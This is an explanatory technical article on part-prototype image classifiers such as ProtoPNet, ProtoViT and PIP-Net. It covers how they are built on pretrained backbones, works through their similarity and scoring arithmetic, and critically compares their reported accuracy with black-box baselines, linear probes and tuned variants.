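# Accuracy and transparency of part-prototype classifiers built on pretrained backbones

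## How a part-prototype classifier is built on a pretrained backbone

A part-prototype classifier is a neural network that labels an image by comparing regions of it with stored regions of training images. Given a photograph of a woodpecker, it might match one region to the head of a particular training bird and another region to the wing of a different one. Each match has a score, and the scores add up to a total for every species. An ordinary image classifier provides no such list of matches, and the steps it takes from pixels to label mean little to a person. In *This looks like what?*, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) collected 53 papers on part-prototype models from leading venues between 2019 and 2025, 42 of them about images.

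A part-prototype classifier has two pieces. The *backbone* is a large network, already trained on other images, that turns a picture into a grid of feature vectors, each a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. The *head* is the set of layers on top that turns those vectors into class scores by comparing them with *prototypes*, stored vectors that each stand for a part of a training image. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018; published in 2019) introduced the design under the name ProtoPNet and concluded that a network can gain interpretability "without losing much accuracy".

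A person can follow the arithmetic of the head but not that of the backbone, which has millions of parameters. The matching accuracy may mean that comparison with prototypes is a good way to recognise birds, or it may mean that the backbone had already separated the species and almost any sensible head would have done as well.

### From pixels to a grid of feature vectors

Two families of backbone are in common use, and they arrive at the grid by different routes.

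A convolutional network processes an image in layers, starting with the image itself. Each layer slides small filters over its input to combine neighbouring values, and at intervals a pooling step shrinks the grid of values. VGG-16, one of the backbones in ProtoPNet, has thirteen convolutional layers and five pooling steps, each of which halves the width and height. An image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a grid of 7 by 7 positions, with one feature vector at each. The output has shape $H \times W \times D$, where $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the grid and $D$ is the number of values in each vector.

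A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector, called a token. Its layers then use attention to let every token take in information from every other token. The number of patch tokens stays the same throughout, so the output grid has one token per patch. In one set-up in *CanViT* (2026), an image of 512 by 512 pixels is cut into patches of 16 by 16, which gives 1,024 patch tokens. Most vision transformers also have a CLS token, which has no location and collects a summary of the whole image. Ordinary classifiers usually take the label from this token. Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn (2026) discarded it when they built an interpretable classifier in *DINO-QPM*, because they could not trace its contents to any place in the image.

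The vector at a grid position only loosely describes the pixels underneath it. The pixels that can influence one vector may cover most of the image in a deep convolutional network, and they cover all of it in a transformer. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) argues that models of the ProtoPNet type in most cases localise to the full image and not to an object part. Zimmermann and colleagues recount earlier work by Darcet and colleagues, who found that transformers use some patches in uninformative areas to store information about the whole image, and who proposed adding "register" tokens to hold that information instead. Without these tokens, a prototype could in principle match a patch of empty sky because the backbone had stored information there about a bird elsewhere in the image.

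The backbone gets its weights from *pretraining* on a large image collection. In supervised pretraining, the network learns to predict the label of each image, usually from the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. Self-supervised pretraining uses images without labels. In DINO ("self-distillation with no labels"), a widely used method, two copies of a network receive different crops of the same image, and one learns to reproduce the other's output. Its successor, DINOv2, applies the idea to a much larger, curated collection. Neither kind of pretraining requires a feature vector to represent something a person would call a part, so any distinctive vectors for heads or wings are a by-product.

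The backbone can be *frozen*, so that its weights stay fixed while the head trains, or *fine-tuned*, so that it trains further on the target task. *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for extracting part-like concepts from frozen features, classifies ProtoPNet and its successor PIP-Net as changing the backbone and the more recent ProtoQuant as keeping it frozen. Training can also combine the two approaches. *Learning Support and Trivial Prototypes for Interpretable Image Classification* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) freezes the backbone for five warm-up epochs (passes through the training data) and then trains it jointly with the prototypes, so its model counts as fine-tuned.

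Whether the backbone is frozen or fine-tuned affects what a good match between a feature vector and a prototype means. If the backbone is frozen, training can move the prototypes towards useful feature vectors but cannot change the feature vectors themselves. If it is fine-tuned, training can also move the feature vectors towards the prototypes. The backbone, which people cannot read, then adapts until the readable, prototype-based part of the model gives the right answers.

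### ProtoPNet step by step

Chen and colleagues developed ProtoPNet mainly on CUB-200-2011, a photo dataset of 200 bird species with about 30 training images per species. They enlarged the training set to roughly 1,200 images per species by rotating, skewing, distorting and mirroring the originals. The model has ten prototypes for each species, 2,000 in all.

*Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) describes the architecture as a backbone $f$, followed by a prototype layer $g$ and a final linear layer $h$, so the prediction for an image $x$ is $h(g(f(x)))$.

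The backbone first computes a feature vector $z_u$ at each grid position $u$. The first version of ProtoPNet adds two small convolutional layers between the pretrained backbone and the prototypes. These layers process each grid position separately. They belong to the head because they come after the backbone, but they are no easier to interpret than the backbone.

The prototype layer then computes the squared Euclidean distance between each feature vector and each prototype $p_j$, which is the sum of the squared differences between their entries.

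$$d_{j,u} = \lVert z_u - p_j \rVert^2$$

A small distance should count as strong evidence, so the next step turns distances into similarities that grow as the distance shrinks. It then keeps only the largest similarity anywhere in the image:

$$s_j = \max_u \; \log\left(1 + \frac{1}{d_{j,u} + \epsilon}\right)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Ignoring it, a squared distance of 1 gives a similarity of 0.69, a distance of 0.1 gives 2.40, and a distance of 0.01 gives 4.62. The scale is logarithmic at small distances, so a modest difference between the scores in a printed explanation can correspond to a large ratio between distances. In Chen and colleagues' example of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head matches its prototype with a score of 6.499 and the wing with 4.392. These scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.0015 and 0.0125, which differ by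 a factor of about eight.

Taking the maximum also means that a part appearing twice counts only once, and that every prototype contributes something, even one with no good match in the picture.

Finally, each class $k$ receives a weighted sum of the similarities:

$$\text{score}_k = \sum_j w_{k,j} \, s_j$$

A standard function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the class with the highest score wins.

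### Three stages of training

During the opening stage Chen and colleagues hold the weights of the final layer fixed. A prototype has weight 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class, so resemblance to a cardinal's head raises the score for "cardinal" and lowers the score for everything else. With those weights in place, gradient descent adjusts the backbone, the added layers and the prototypes together, to minimise

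$$\text{CrossEntropy} + \lambda_1 \, \text{Clst} + \lambda_2 \, \text{Sep}$$

The cross-entropy term penalises wrong labels. The cluster term, Clst, is the smallest squared distance between any of an image's feature vectors and any prototype of its own class, averaged over the training images. Minimising it pulls at least one feature vector in each image towards a prototype of the correct class. The separation term, Sep, is the same calculation with the prototypes of all the other classes and the sign reversed, so minimising it pushes the image's features away from those prototypes. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight the cluster and separation terms. The head is trained using only species labels, without labels for body parts such as wings.

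At the end of this stage a prototype is still an abstract vector that need not correspond to any image. *Projection* fixes that. It replaces each prototype with the nearest feature vector from a real training image of the same class:

$$p_j \leftarrow \arg\min_{z \in \mathcal{Z}_j} \lVert z - p_j \rVert^2$$

where $\mathcal{Z}_j$ contains the feature vectors at all positions of all training images of that class. (Chen and colleagues prove that, under stated conditions, a small enough move leaves confident correct predictions unchanged.) After projection the sentence "this looks like that" has a definite "that": a known position in a known photograph. Some later models built on transformers skip the step, and for those the picture shown beside a prototype is only an illustration of it.

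The picture is a crop of the source photograph. To make it, the finished model processes the photograph, and the resulting grid of similarities is enlarged to the photograph's size. The crop is the smallest rectangle that contains the top five per cent of values. Enlarging the grid relies on the loose assumption, noted above, that grid positions correspond to image regions.

The last stage adjusts only the weights of the final layer. It minimises cross-entropy plus a penalty on the absolute size of the weights between prototypes and classes other than their own. The problem is convex, so any local optimum is also a global one, and the penalty drives most of the −0.5 values towards zero. Chen and colleagues wanted this because they consider reasoning by elimination ("a jay, because it lacks the features of a cardinal") a poor explanation. Elhadri and colleagues describe ProtoPNet's weights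 as strictly positive, but the original procedure only discourages negative ones. Donnelly and colleagues set every connection to a foreign class to exactly zero.

### A prediction worked by hand

A toy model has two classes, cardinal and jay, and three prototypes: a cardinal's head, a cardinal's wing and a jay's wing. Its backbone turns a test image into a grid of four positions. The similarities below are invented.

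| Prototype | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardinal head | 0.4 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Cardinal wing | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Jay wing | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 2.0 |

With the initial weights, the score for cardinal is 3.0 + 1.2 − 0.5 × 2.0 = 3.2, and the score for jay is 2.0 − 0.5 × (3.0 + 1.2) = −0.1. Softmax turns the difference of 3.3 into a probability of about 96 per cent for cardinal. If the last training stage has reduced the negative weights to zero, the scores are 4.2 and 2.0, and the probability is about 90 per cent.

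A reader can see that the wing resembles the jay prototype more than the cardinal one, and that the head determined the decision. If the head prototype came from a photograph of a bird feeder, the reader would have good reason to distrust the answer.

Suppose the backbone produces a different vector at the top right for a second photograph of the same bird, taken in slightly different light, and the similarity there falls from 3.0 to 0.5. The best match for the cardinal head is now 0.6, at the bottom left, where the wing is. With the initial weights, the cardinal gets 0.6 + 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.8 and the jay gets 2.0 − 0.9 = 1.1, so the label changes from cardinal to jay. Every step of the calculation is still correct, but it doesn't show why the vector changed.

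### What a reader can check

For any prediction, a reader with access to the model can confirm which training image a prototype came from, recompute the distance between two vectors, convert it to a similarity, verify the maximum, and add up the weighted similarities. In the full bird model, each class has ten prototypes, so once the weights on other classes' prototypes are near zero, a class score is mostly the sum of ten weighted similarities.

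A part-prototype classifier does not explain how the backbone turns an image into a feature vector. This step occurs twice in every comparison, once for the test image and once for the training image that supplied the prototype. A small distance between two vectors means that the backbone represents the two image regions similarly, but it does not show whether the similarity lies in colour, shape, texture, or something in the surroundings. Elhadri and colleagues list this among the open problems of part-prototype models.

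Researchers disagree about whether a model with such a gap should be called "interpretable". Zimmermann and colleagues call the interpretability of prototype models deceiving because nothing ensures that the model's similarity scores match human judgments of similarity. Chen and colleagues argue more narrowly that ProtoPNet's similarity scores are used to compute the label, unlike *post-hoc* explanations, which are fitted to a finished network. This is true by construction for every step after the feature vectors.

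### Accuracy parity, and parity with what

*Accuracy parity* means accuracy close to that of a comparison model. The literature uses three comparison models, so a claim of parity means little unless we know which one was used.

The *black-box counterpart* is the same backbone with an ordinary, unconstrained classification head, trained on the same task. It is the natural control for measuring any accuracy lost by using the prototype head. A fair comparison requires training both models on the same data, so Chen and colleagues trained their baselines on the same enlarged set of cropped bird images as their prototype model.

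The ordinary head is also very simple in many networks. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) describes it as having a single vector $v_k$ for each class. The class score is the product of the feature vector with $v_k$, averaged over all grid positions.

$$\text{score}_k = \frac{1}{HW} \sum_u z_u \cdot v_k$$

A reader can follow the ordinary head's calculation as easily as ProtoPNet's sum, and can even map the contributions back onto the grid. The black-box model is opaque because of its backbone, which the prototype model also has. The prototype head adds several vectors per class where the ordinary head has one, and each is identical to the feature vector of a known training patch. If the two models are equally accurate, that shows one simple head can replace the other without losing accuracy, but not how much of the accuracy either head is responsible for. Fine-tuning also makes the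 comparison less controlled, since the two backbones start out identical and then train under different losses.

A *linear probe* is a single linear layer trained on the output of a frozen backbone. *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026) describes the usual procedure for ImageNet, in which the layer maps the backbone's features to 1,000 classes. The probe's accuracy measures how well pretraining alone has separated the classes, and current backbones separate them very well. *DINOv3* (2025), which presents a successor to DINOv2, reports linear-probe accuracy on CUB-200-2011 of 92.4 per cent for its largest model and 91.6 per cent for DINOv2. On Stanford Cars, with 196 car models, the figures are 95.0 and 94.6 per cent. A prototype head that reaches similar accuracy on the same frozen backbone has preserved information that was already there in easily usable form, which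 is useful but different from discovering how to tell bird species or car models apart.

When an interpretable head beats a linear probe, its interpretable structure may not be the reason, because a single linear layer is a weak learner and many interpretable heads contain more than that. DINO-QPM, a relative of the prototype models that describes each bird species by five features out of a shared fifty, is more accurate than the linear probe on DINOv2. But it first passes every patch vector through a small multi-layer network, and Zimmermann and colleagues explain that the interpretable layer alone has no capacity for such a transformation. The extra accuracy could therefore come from the added network. The inputs may also differ. Some probes read only the CLS token and others also use the average of the patch vectors, while a prototype head that works on patches may have access to different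 information from either.

The remaining candidate is the *best published model* on the benchmark. It may have a different backbone, larger images, more pretraining data or extra annotation, so a gap in accuracy, or the lack of one, has many possible causes. In their comparison, Chen and colleagues had to mark which rivals used full images, crops or labelled bird parts. To get near the top of that list, they added together the class scores of three ProtoPNets, so each prediction used three backbones. The best published model is probably the comparison that matters to someone choosing a classifier to deploy, but it is the least useful of the three for working out where the accuracy comes from.

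Whether a part-prototype classifier seems accurate can depend on the baseline. ProtoPNet on VGG-16 scored 76.1 per cent on cropped bird images, slightly above the 74.6 per cent of its black-box counterpart. That is still about sixteen points below a single linear layer on DINOv3.

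## Accuracy when the backbone is fine-tuned along with the prototypes

ProtoPNet is less accurate than its black-box counterpart on most backbones, although it leads by 1.5 points on VGG-16. Later part-prototype classifiers with fine-tuned backbones do better, and several papers report higher accuracy than the black-box counterpart. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from better prototypes, because new models usually also change the backbone, training recipe or similarity measure.

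### Prototype models beside their black-box counterparts

Willard, Mokel and colleagues (2024), in *This Looks Better than That*, set ProtoPNet and its successor Deformable ProtoPNet beside ordinary classifiers on six convolutional backbones. Deformable ProtoPNet splits each prototype into smaller pieces that can shift to follow the pose of the bird. The table gives accuracy in per cent on full photographs from CUB-200-2011, which are harder than the cropped images that Chen and colleagues used. (The paper appears to swap the DenseNet and VGG headings in its main table. The figures here follow its other tables.)

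| Backbone | Black-box counterpart | ProtoPNet | Deformable ProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 70.9 | 70.3 | 76.0 |
| VGG-19 | 71.3 | 72.6 | 76.1 |
| ResNet-34 | 76.0 | 72.4 | 76.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 78.7 | 81.1 | 86.4 |
| DenseNet-121 | 78.2 | 74.0 | 78.9 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.0 | 75.4 | 80.8 |

ProtoPNet trails on four of the six backbones, by as much as 4.6 points on DenseNet-161. Deformable ProtoPNet leads on all six, though by less than a point on three of them. Its largest lead is on ResNet-50, but Willard and colleagues' ResNet-50 starts from weights pretrained on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs labelled by species. This would give a prototype model an advantage over any black-box model that started from ImageNet.

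All of these are single networks, unlike the sum of three ProtoPNets behind Chen and colleagues' best result. ST-ProtoPNet, the model with "support" and "trivial" prototypes, is also a single network, with two branches on one backbone. Moffett, Willard and colleagues (2026) retrained it on full bird photographs in *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*. They report accuracies of 78.1 per cent on DenseNet-161, 86.5 on ResNet-50 (with iNaturalist weights again) and 74.2 on VGG-19 in their appendix. These are 1.9 points lower than the black-box figures above on DenseNet-161, 7.8 higher on ResNet-50 and 2.9 higher on VGG-19. The two sets of figures come from different papers, so a difference of a point or two means little.

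The results differ with newer backbones. *PIP-Net* (Nauta and colleagues, 2023) has no stored prototype vectors. Each number in a feature vector acts as a prototype score, and a softmax at every grid position pushes the position towards a single prototype. The final layer allows only positive weights. *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (Ma, Donnelly and colleagues, 2024) introduces ProtoViT, which keeps stored prototypes but compares them with the tokens of a vision transformer. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) lists both models alongside black-box classifiers, and Ma and colleagues also report their own baselines.

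| Model and backbone | Source of baseline | Birds: prototype model | Birds: black box | Cars: prototype model | Cars: black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, ResNet-50 | Janusz and colleagues | 82.0 | 84.5 | 86.5 | 89.0 |
| PIP-Net, ConvNeXt-Tiny | Janusz and colleagues | 84.3 | 88.4 | 88.2 | 92.4 |
| ProtoViT, DeiT-Tiny | Ma and colleagues | 82.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 86.2 |
| ProtoViT, DeiT-Small | Ma and colleagues | 85.4 | 84.3 | 91.8 | 90.1 |
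| ProtoViT, DeiT-Small | Janusz and colleagues | 85.4 | 86.9 | 91.8 | 89.9 |
| ProtoViT, CaiT-XXS 24 | Ma and colleagues | 85.8 | 84.0 | 92.4 | 90.2 |

PIP-Net loses between 2.5 and 4.2 points of accuracy on the two datasets. On birds, ProtoViT beats the black-box DeiT-Small by 1.1 points in Ma and colleagues' paper but trails it by 1.5 points in Janusz and colleagues' paper. ProtoViT's own accuracy is the same in both, but the DeiT-Small baseline is 2.6 points higher in the second. Ma and colleagues took their baseline from an earlier paper on ProtoPFormer, another prototype model for transformers. Janusz and colleagues cite a later version of DeiT, so the two baselines may not share pretrained weights. On cars, ProtoViT beats both baselines by nearly two points.

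Such tables may also include ensembles without labelling them. Janusz and colleagues list ProtoPool, a model whose classes share prototypes, at 91.6 per cent on Stanford Cars with ResNet-50, while Moffett and colleagues' appendix lists 88.9 per cent for the same model and backbone. The higher figure may come from several networks combined.

### How ProtoViT compares prototypes with tokens

A ProtoPNet prototype is one vector from a 7 by 7 grid. The transformers in ProtoViT produce a 14 by 14 grid, so one token covers a quarter of the area of a ProtoPNet prototype. Ma and colleagues therefore build each prototype from four *sub-prototypes*, each the size of one token, to cover about the same area. With ten prototypes for each bird species, the model has 2,000 prototypes and up to 8,000 sub-prototypes.

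Before any comparison, ProtoViT subtracts the class token (CLS) from every patch token:

$$z_i = z_i^{\text{patch}} - z^{\text{class}}$$

The idea is that the remainder represents what is distinctive about position $i$ relative to the picture as a whole. ProtoViT then measures how well a token matches a sub-prototype by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\cos(z, p) = \frac{z \cdot p}{\lVert z \rVert \, \lVert p \rVert}$$

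The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

A greedy procedure matches tokens to sub-prototypes. It first matches the pair with the highest cosine similarity anywhere in the image and removes both from further matching. It then picks the next best pair, considering only tokens adjacent to the last one chosen, and repeats this step until every sub-prototype has a token. The parts of a prototype can therefore cover an irregular shape, such as a bent neck, without scattering across the image.

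Suppose a prototype has only two sub-prototypes, A and B, and the image has four tokens in a row. The similarities below are invented.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.85 |

The best pair is A with token 1. Token 1 is then unavailable and token 4 is too far away, so B pairs with token 2. The prototype's score is 0.90 + 0.50 = 1.40. If the procedure ignored adjacency, B would pair with token 4 and the score would be 1.75, but half of the part would be at the other end of the picture.

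Not every bird part needs four tokens, so each sub-prototype has a switch that training can turn off. Writing $m_{jk}$ for the switch (1 for on, 0 for off) and $z_{i(k)}$ for the token that the procedure assigned to sub-prototype $k$, the score of prototype $j$ is

$$s_j = \frac{K}{\sum_k m_{jk}} \sum_{k=1}^{K} m_{jk} \cos(z_{i(k)}, p_{jk})$$

with $K = 4$ in the real model. The fraction in front compensates for missing pieces. With B off in the toy example, the prototype scores 2 × 0.90 = 1.80. A final linear layer turns prototype scores into class scores, much as in ProtoPNet.

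Training begins with five epochs in which the backbone barely changes, followed by ten in which the backbone and prototypes are trained together. The loss combines cosine versions of ProtoPNet's cluster and separation terms with a *coherence* term and an *orthogonality* term. The coherence term penalises dissimilarity between the two least similar sub-prototypes in a prototype, to discourage mixtures such as half a wing and half a belly. The orthogonality term pushes prototypes of the same class apart. The next steps train the switches, project every prototype onto real training tokens, and readjust the last layer. Ma and colleagues criticise the decision to leave projection out of ProtoPFormer after accuracy fell.

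In an ablation on birds with a DeiT-Small backbone, ProtoViT reaches 85.5 per cent accuracy with greedy matching and the class token but neither the adjacency rule nor the coherence term. Adding these two constraints, which make the prototypes easier to read, lowers accuracy only to 85.4. Removing the class token from the full model lowers it to 84.1, slightly below the 84.3 of Ma and colleagues' own black-box baseline. ProtoViT's whole lead on birds with this backbone therefore depends on mixing the class token's summary of the entire image into every token before the comparison with the prototypes. Zimmermann and colleagues discarded the class token as untraceable. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that it carries global information, and found that including it made the location of the best match less stable when they disturbed the image.

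### Tuning the original ProtoPNet

Willard and colleagues suspected that later models had overtaken ProtoPNet partly because of better tuning. A part-prototype classifier has many settings that are not learned by gradient descent, including learning rates, the weights on the cluster and separation terms, and the numbers of prototypes per class and extra layers after the backbone. Papers seldom document how these settings were chosen. If one team tries five combinations and another five hundred, the second team's model may be more accurate even if its design is no better.

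To even this out, they gave each model the same computing budget. For each setting, on each of the six backbones, the search ran for three days on four graphics processors. It used Bayesian optimisation, in which a statistical model that needs little computation is fitted to the completed runs and predicts which hyperparameter values are worth trying next. They held back a tenth of the training images to choose among runs.

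The comparison covered three models: the original ProtoPNet with Euclidean distance, a ProtoPNet with cosine similarity, and a version with cosine similarity and deformable prototypes. The second differs from the first only in how it measures similarity, and the third differs from the second only in that its prototypes can change shape.

On all six backbones, models using cosine similarity with the search's starting settings were more accurate than the best Euclidean model the search found. Deformable prototypes made little difference to accuracy. The accuracies below are on full bird photographs, for the run that did best on the held-out images.

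| Backbone | ProtoPNet with cosine, tuned | Deformable with cosine, tuned | Tuned ProtoPNet minus earlier ProtoPNet | Tuned ProtoPNet minus black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.2 | 74.4 | +3.9 | +3.3 |
| VGG-19 | 74.1 | 74.0 | +1.5 | +2.8 |
| ResNet-34 | 74.4 | 73.6 | +2.0 | −1.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 86.4 | 85.5 | +5.3 | +7.7 |
| DenseNet-121 | 75.5 | 75.4 | +1.5 | −2.7 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.7 | 79.1 | +5.3 | +0.7 |

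Willard and colleagues conclude that recent gains in accuracy "may be misattributed" to new kinds of prototype when they came from cosine similarity and careful tuning. This is plausible because Deformable ProtoPNet and TesNet, a model that pushes the prototypes of a class towards right angles with one another, both introduced their new structure together with a switch away from Euclidean distance. Readers of those papers could not have separated the effects of the two changes.

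The tuned ProtoPNet essentially equals the earlier accuracy of Deformable ProtoPNet on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161. It falls 1.8 to 3.4 points short on the other four backbones. That gap shrinks to between 1.2 and 1.5 points if one picks the run with the best test score, as papers without a validation set in effect do. Deformable prototypes have more settings to tune and took longer to reach their best result, so a fixed budget may put them at a disadvantage.

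The amount of tuning also affects the comparison with ordinary classifiers. Willard and colleagues searched for good settings for the prototype models but not for their black-box counterparts. The prototype model's 0.7-point lead on DenseNet-161 could easily vanish if the ordinary head were also tuned for twelve processor-days.

### Cosine against Euclidean similarity in five models

Moffett and colleagues repeated the experiment with five architectures on three backbones. Besides the models already mentioned, they tested ProtoTree, which replaces the final weighted sum with a decision tree. Each cell below gives accuracy on full bird photographs, first with Euclidean distance and then with cosine similarity. The figures come from their appendix and are for the run that did best on validation images.

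| Model | DenseNet-161 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 69.2 → 78.6 | 84.5 → 86.5 | 69.2 → 73.4 |
| TesNet | 74.0 → 77.4 | 86.3 → 86.2 | 66.0 → 72.5 |
| ST-ProtoPNet | 76.5 → 78.1 | 82.8 → 86.5 | 64.8 → 74.2 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 50.0 → 76.9 | 76.3 → 86.1 | 46.5 → 73.4 |
| ProtoTree | 40.5 → 64.2 | 73.6 → 82.5 | 12.4 → 57.0 |

Cosine similarity beats Euclidean distance in fourteen of fifteen cells and trails by 0.1 points in the other. But the size of the gaps partly reflects the training schedule. Moffett and colleagues' epochs are a tenth as long as those of the original ProtoPNet, and they think the longer schedule probably helped Euclidean models reach reasonable accuracy. ProtoPNet with Euclidean distance had earlier reached 75.4 per cent on DenseNet-161, against 69.2 here. Using the earlier figure reduces cosine's advantage on that backbone from 9.4 points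 to 3.2. The Deformable ProtoPNet row also exaggerates the gap, because that model's design assumes vectors of fixed length and was not meant for Euclidean distance.

The better match for a prototype can depend on whether similarity is measured by Euclidean distance or cosine. For the prototype (1, 2), the feature vector (2, 4) has a cosine of 1 because it points in the same direction, but its squared distance is 5 because it is twice as long. The feature vector (1, 1) has a cosine of about 0.95 and a squared distance of only 1. It is therefore the better match under ProtoPNet's original measure, which uses Euclidean distance, while (2, 4) is the better match under cosine.

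Cosine therefore ignores length, but it differs from ProtoPNet's measure in another way as well, since the original also passes the distance through a logarithm. Moffett and colleagues separated the two differences with a control that scales all vectors to length 1 and then applies the original formula. For vectors of length 1,

$$\lVert z - p \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos(z, p)$$

so a smaller distance always means a larger cosine. Given the same features, the control and the cosine model must pick the same best position for every prototype. Only the steepness of the score near a perfect match differs.

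On DenseNet-161, the control scored 77.8 per cent on birds, close to cosine's 78.6 and far above the 69.2 of ordinary Euclidean distance. On ResNet-50 it scored 85.8, compared with 86.5 for cosine and 84.5 for Euclidean distance. So ignoring vector length explains most of cosine's gain on these two backbones. It explains none of the gain on VGG-19, where the control scored 67.3, Euclidean distance 69.2 and cosine 73.4.

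Moffett and colleagues examined the networks' features for an explanation. At the first projection, prototypes in cosine models were closer to images of their own class, relative to images of other classes, than prototypes in Euclidean models were. The Euclidean models also had more *dimensional collapse*, meaning that their features varied mainly along a few directions. When the researchers limited the models to the strongest directions and then added the rest one at a time, Euclidean accuracy rose fast but levelled off below cosine accuracy. The features themselves differ because the backbone trains along with the head, so changing one formula in the head changes what the backbone learns.

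Cosine models worked equally well with or without the extra layers between backbone and prototypes, while Euclidean models needed them. Removing these layers slightly reduces the part of the model that nobody can interpret. Donnelly and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Willard's and Moffett's, have since adopted cosine similarity and Bayesian tuning for the ProtoPNets in their experiments.

*An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (2024) compares four ways to measure similarity to a prototype: Euclidean distance, cosine, a Gaussian in the original feature space, and a Gaussian over cosine values. Li, Rudolf and colleagues develop the last of these in *HyperPG*. A Gaussian has a spread as well as a centre, so one prototype can require a nearly exact match while another allows more variation. In Moffett and colleagues' terms, HyperPG keeps the benefit of ignoring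 vector length but changes the shape of the score, the part of cosine's advantage that their control did not explain.

The Stanford Cars results fit poorly with the claim that cosine similarity is almost all you need. The tuned cosine ProtoPNet beat the Euclidean version on all three backbones, scoring 84.5 per cent on DenseNet-161, 77.9 on ResNet-50 and 82.3 on VGG-19. But the published figures for rival models are far higher, at 92.7 for ST-ProtoPNet and 92.6 for TesNet on DenseNet-161, and 88.9 for ProtoPool on ResNet-50.

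The whole gap shouldn't be credited to the rivals' prototypes, though. The original Euclidean ProtoPNet reached 89.5 per cent on cars with DenseNet-161, according to its own paper, as quoted by Ma and colleagues. Moffett and colleagues' tuned Euclidean version reached 79.8 per cent. Accuracy for the same kind of head on the same kind of backbone thus differed by about ten points between the two set-ups. The training schedule and the data may both have contributed. The original Cars files are no longer available, so Moffett and colleagues used a public copy of undocumented origin with known labelling errors. The experiments on cars can't settle whether earlier gains were misattributed.

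### An independent re-evaluation

Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, rebuilt ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net and trained all three with the same ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 backbone. They made a new split of each dataset, keeping 30 per cent for testing and using the rest for four rounds of training and validation. They ran 50 tuning trials for each model on each dataset.

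| Model | Birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2 ± 1.3 | 82.6 ± 1.1 |
| ProtoPool | 67.3 ± 0.2 | 83.3 ± 0.6 |
| PIP-Net | 74.0 ± 0.6 | 85.8 ± 0.3 |

These bird figures are far below those in Janusz and colleagues' table, where ProtoPool has 85.5 and PIP-Net 82.0 on ResNet-50. Schlinge and colleagues expected a drop because they departed from each model's original recipe to compare all three on equal terms. For example, they replaced PIP-Net's enlarged 28 by 28 feature grid with a 7 by 7 one. A shortage of training images does not explain the drop, because their split leaves about 6,200 bird photographs for training, slightly more than the standard 5,994.

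PIP-Net is the most accurate on both datasets, which is some evidence that its design helps when everything else is equal. ProtoPNet and ProtoPool rank in opposite orders on birds and cars, so neither has a general advantage over the other. The experiment doesn't include a black-box classifier, so it can't be used to measure how much accuracy is lost by using any of the three heads.

Schlinge and colleagues also tested the three models on NICO, a set of ten animal classes that they split so that backgrounds differ between training and test images. All three scored between 89.9 and 91.4 per cent, a spread of 1.5 points, compared with 6.7 on birds. This may be because an ImageNet backbone can already distinguish a few broad kinds of animal, so the choice of head has little effect on accuracy.

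### A cheap head or a strong backbone

When a prototype head is as accurate as a non-prototype head, it can mean that using prototypes barely reduces accuracy, that the backbone supplies most of the accuracy, or both. For example, if both heads score 60 per cent on a weak backbone and 90 per cent on a strong one, using prototypes doesn't reduce accuracy, and the stronger backbone accounts for the whole 30-point gain.

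There is reasonable evidence that a prototype head can lose little or no accuracy, but this depends on the model. ProtoViT beats two separate baselines on cars, and the tuned cosine ProtoPNet beats its untuned black-box counterpart on four of six backbones. PIP-Net loses a few points. ProtoTree does much worse, even with cosine similarity, falling at least 12 points behind the other four architectures on DenseNet-161 and at least 15 behind on VGG-19.

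The best evidence that accuracy depends mainly on the backbone comes from Moffett and colleagues' comparison of five architectures. Excluding ProtoTree, the cosine versions of the other four are within 1.7 points of each other on both DenseNet-161 and VGG-19, and within 0.4 on ResNet-50. Switching the same architecture from VGG-19 to ResNet-50 raises accuracy by 12 to 14 points. Much of that gain may come from ResNet-50's iNaturalist weights, but even between VGG-19 and DenseNet-161 the difference is 3.5 to 5.2 points. On this benchmark, the choice of pretrained network seems to matter more than the prototype design.

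ProtoViT fits the pattern on birds. TesNet on DenseNet-161 scores 81.5 per cent on cropped images, and ProtoViT on DeiT-Small scores 85.4. Ma and colleagues' baseline, an ordinary head on DeiT-Small, scores 84.3, so about 2.8 points of the 3.9-point gain would have come from the new backbone alone. The pattern does not hold on cars, where TesNet on the older DenseNet-161 reaches 92.6 per cent, slightly more than any version of ProtoViT.

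Properly measuring how much accuracy the prototype head loses would require testing each of several backbones with each of several heads, including the ordinary one, with the same tuning budget for every combination. Moffett and colleagues ran most of these experiments but left out the ordinary head.

To measure how much the prototypes contribute, researchers need backbones whose features do not already separate the species. They could train an ordinary head and a prototype head on a network with random starting weights, or on one pretrained on unrelated images. If accuracy fell sharply with the ordinary head but not with the prototype head, the prototypes would be helping to tell species apart. If it fell sharply with both, the original accuracy must have come from pretraining.

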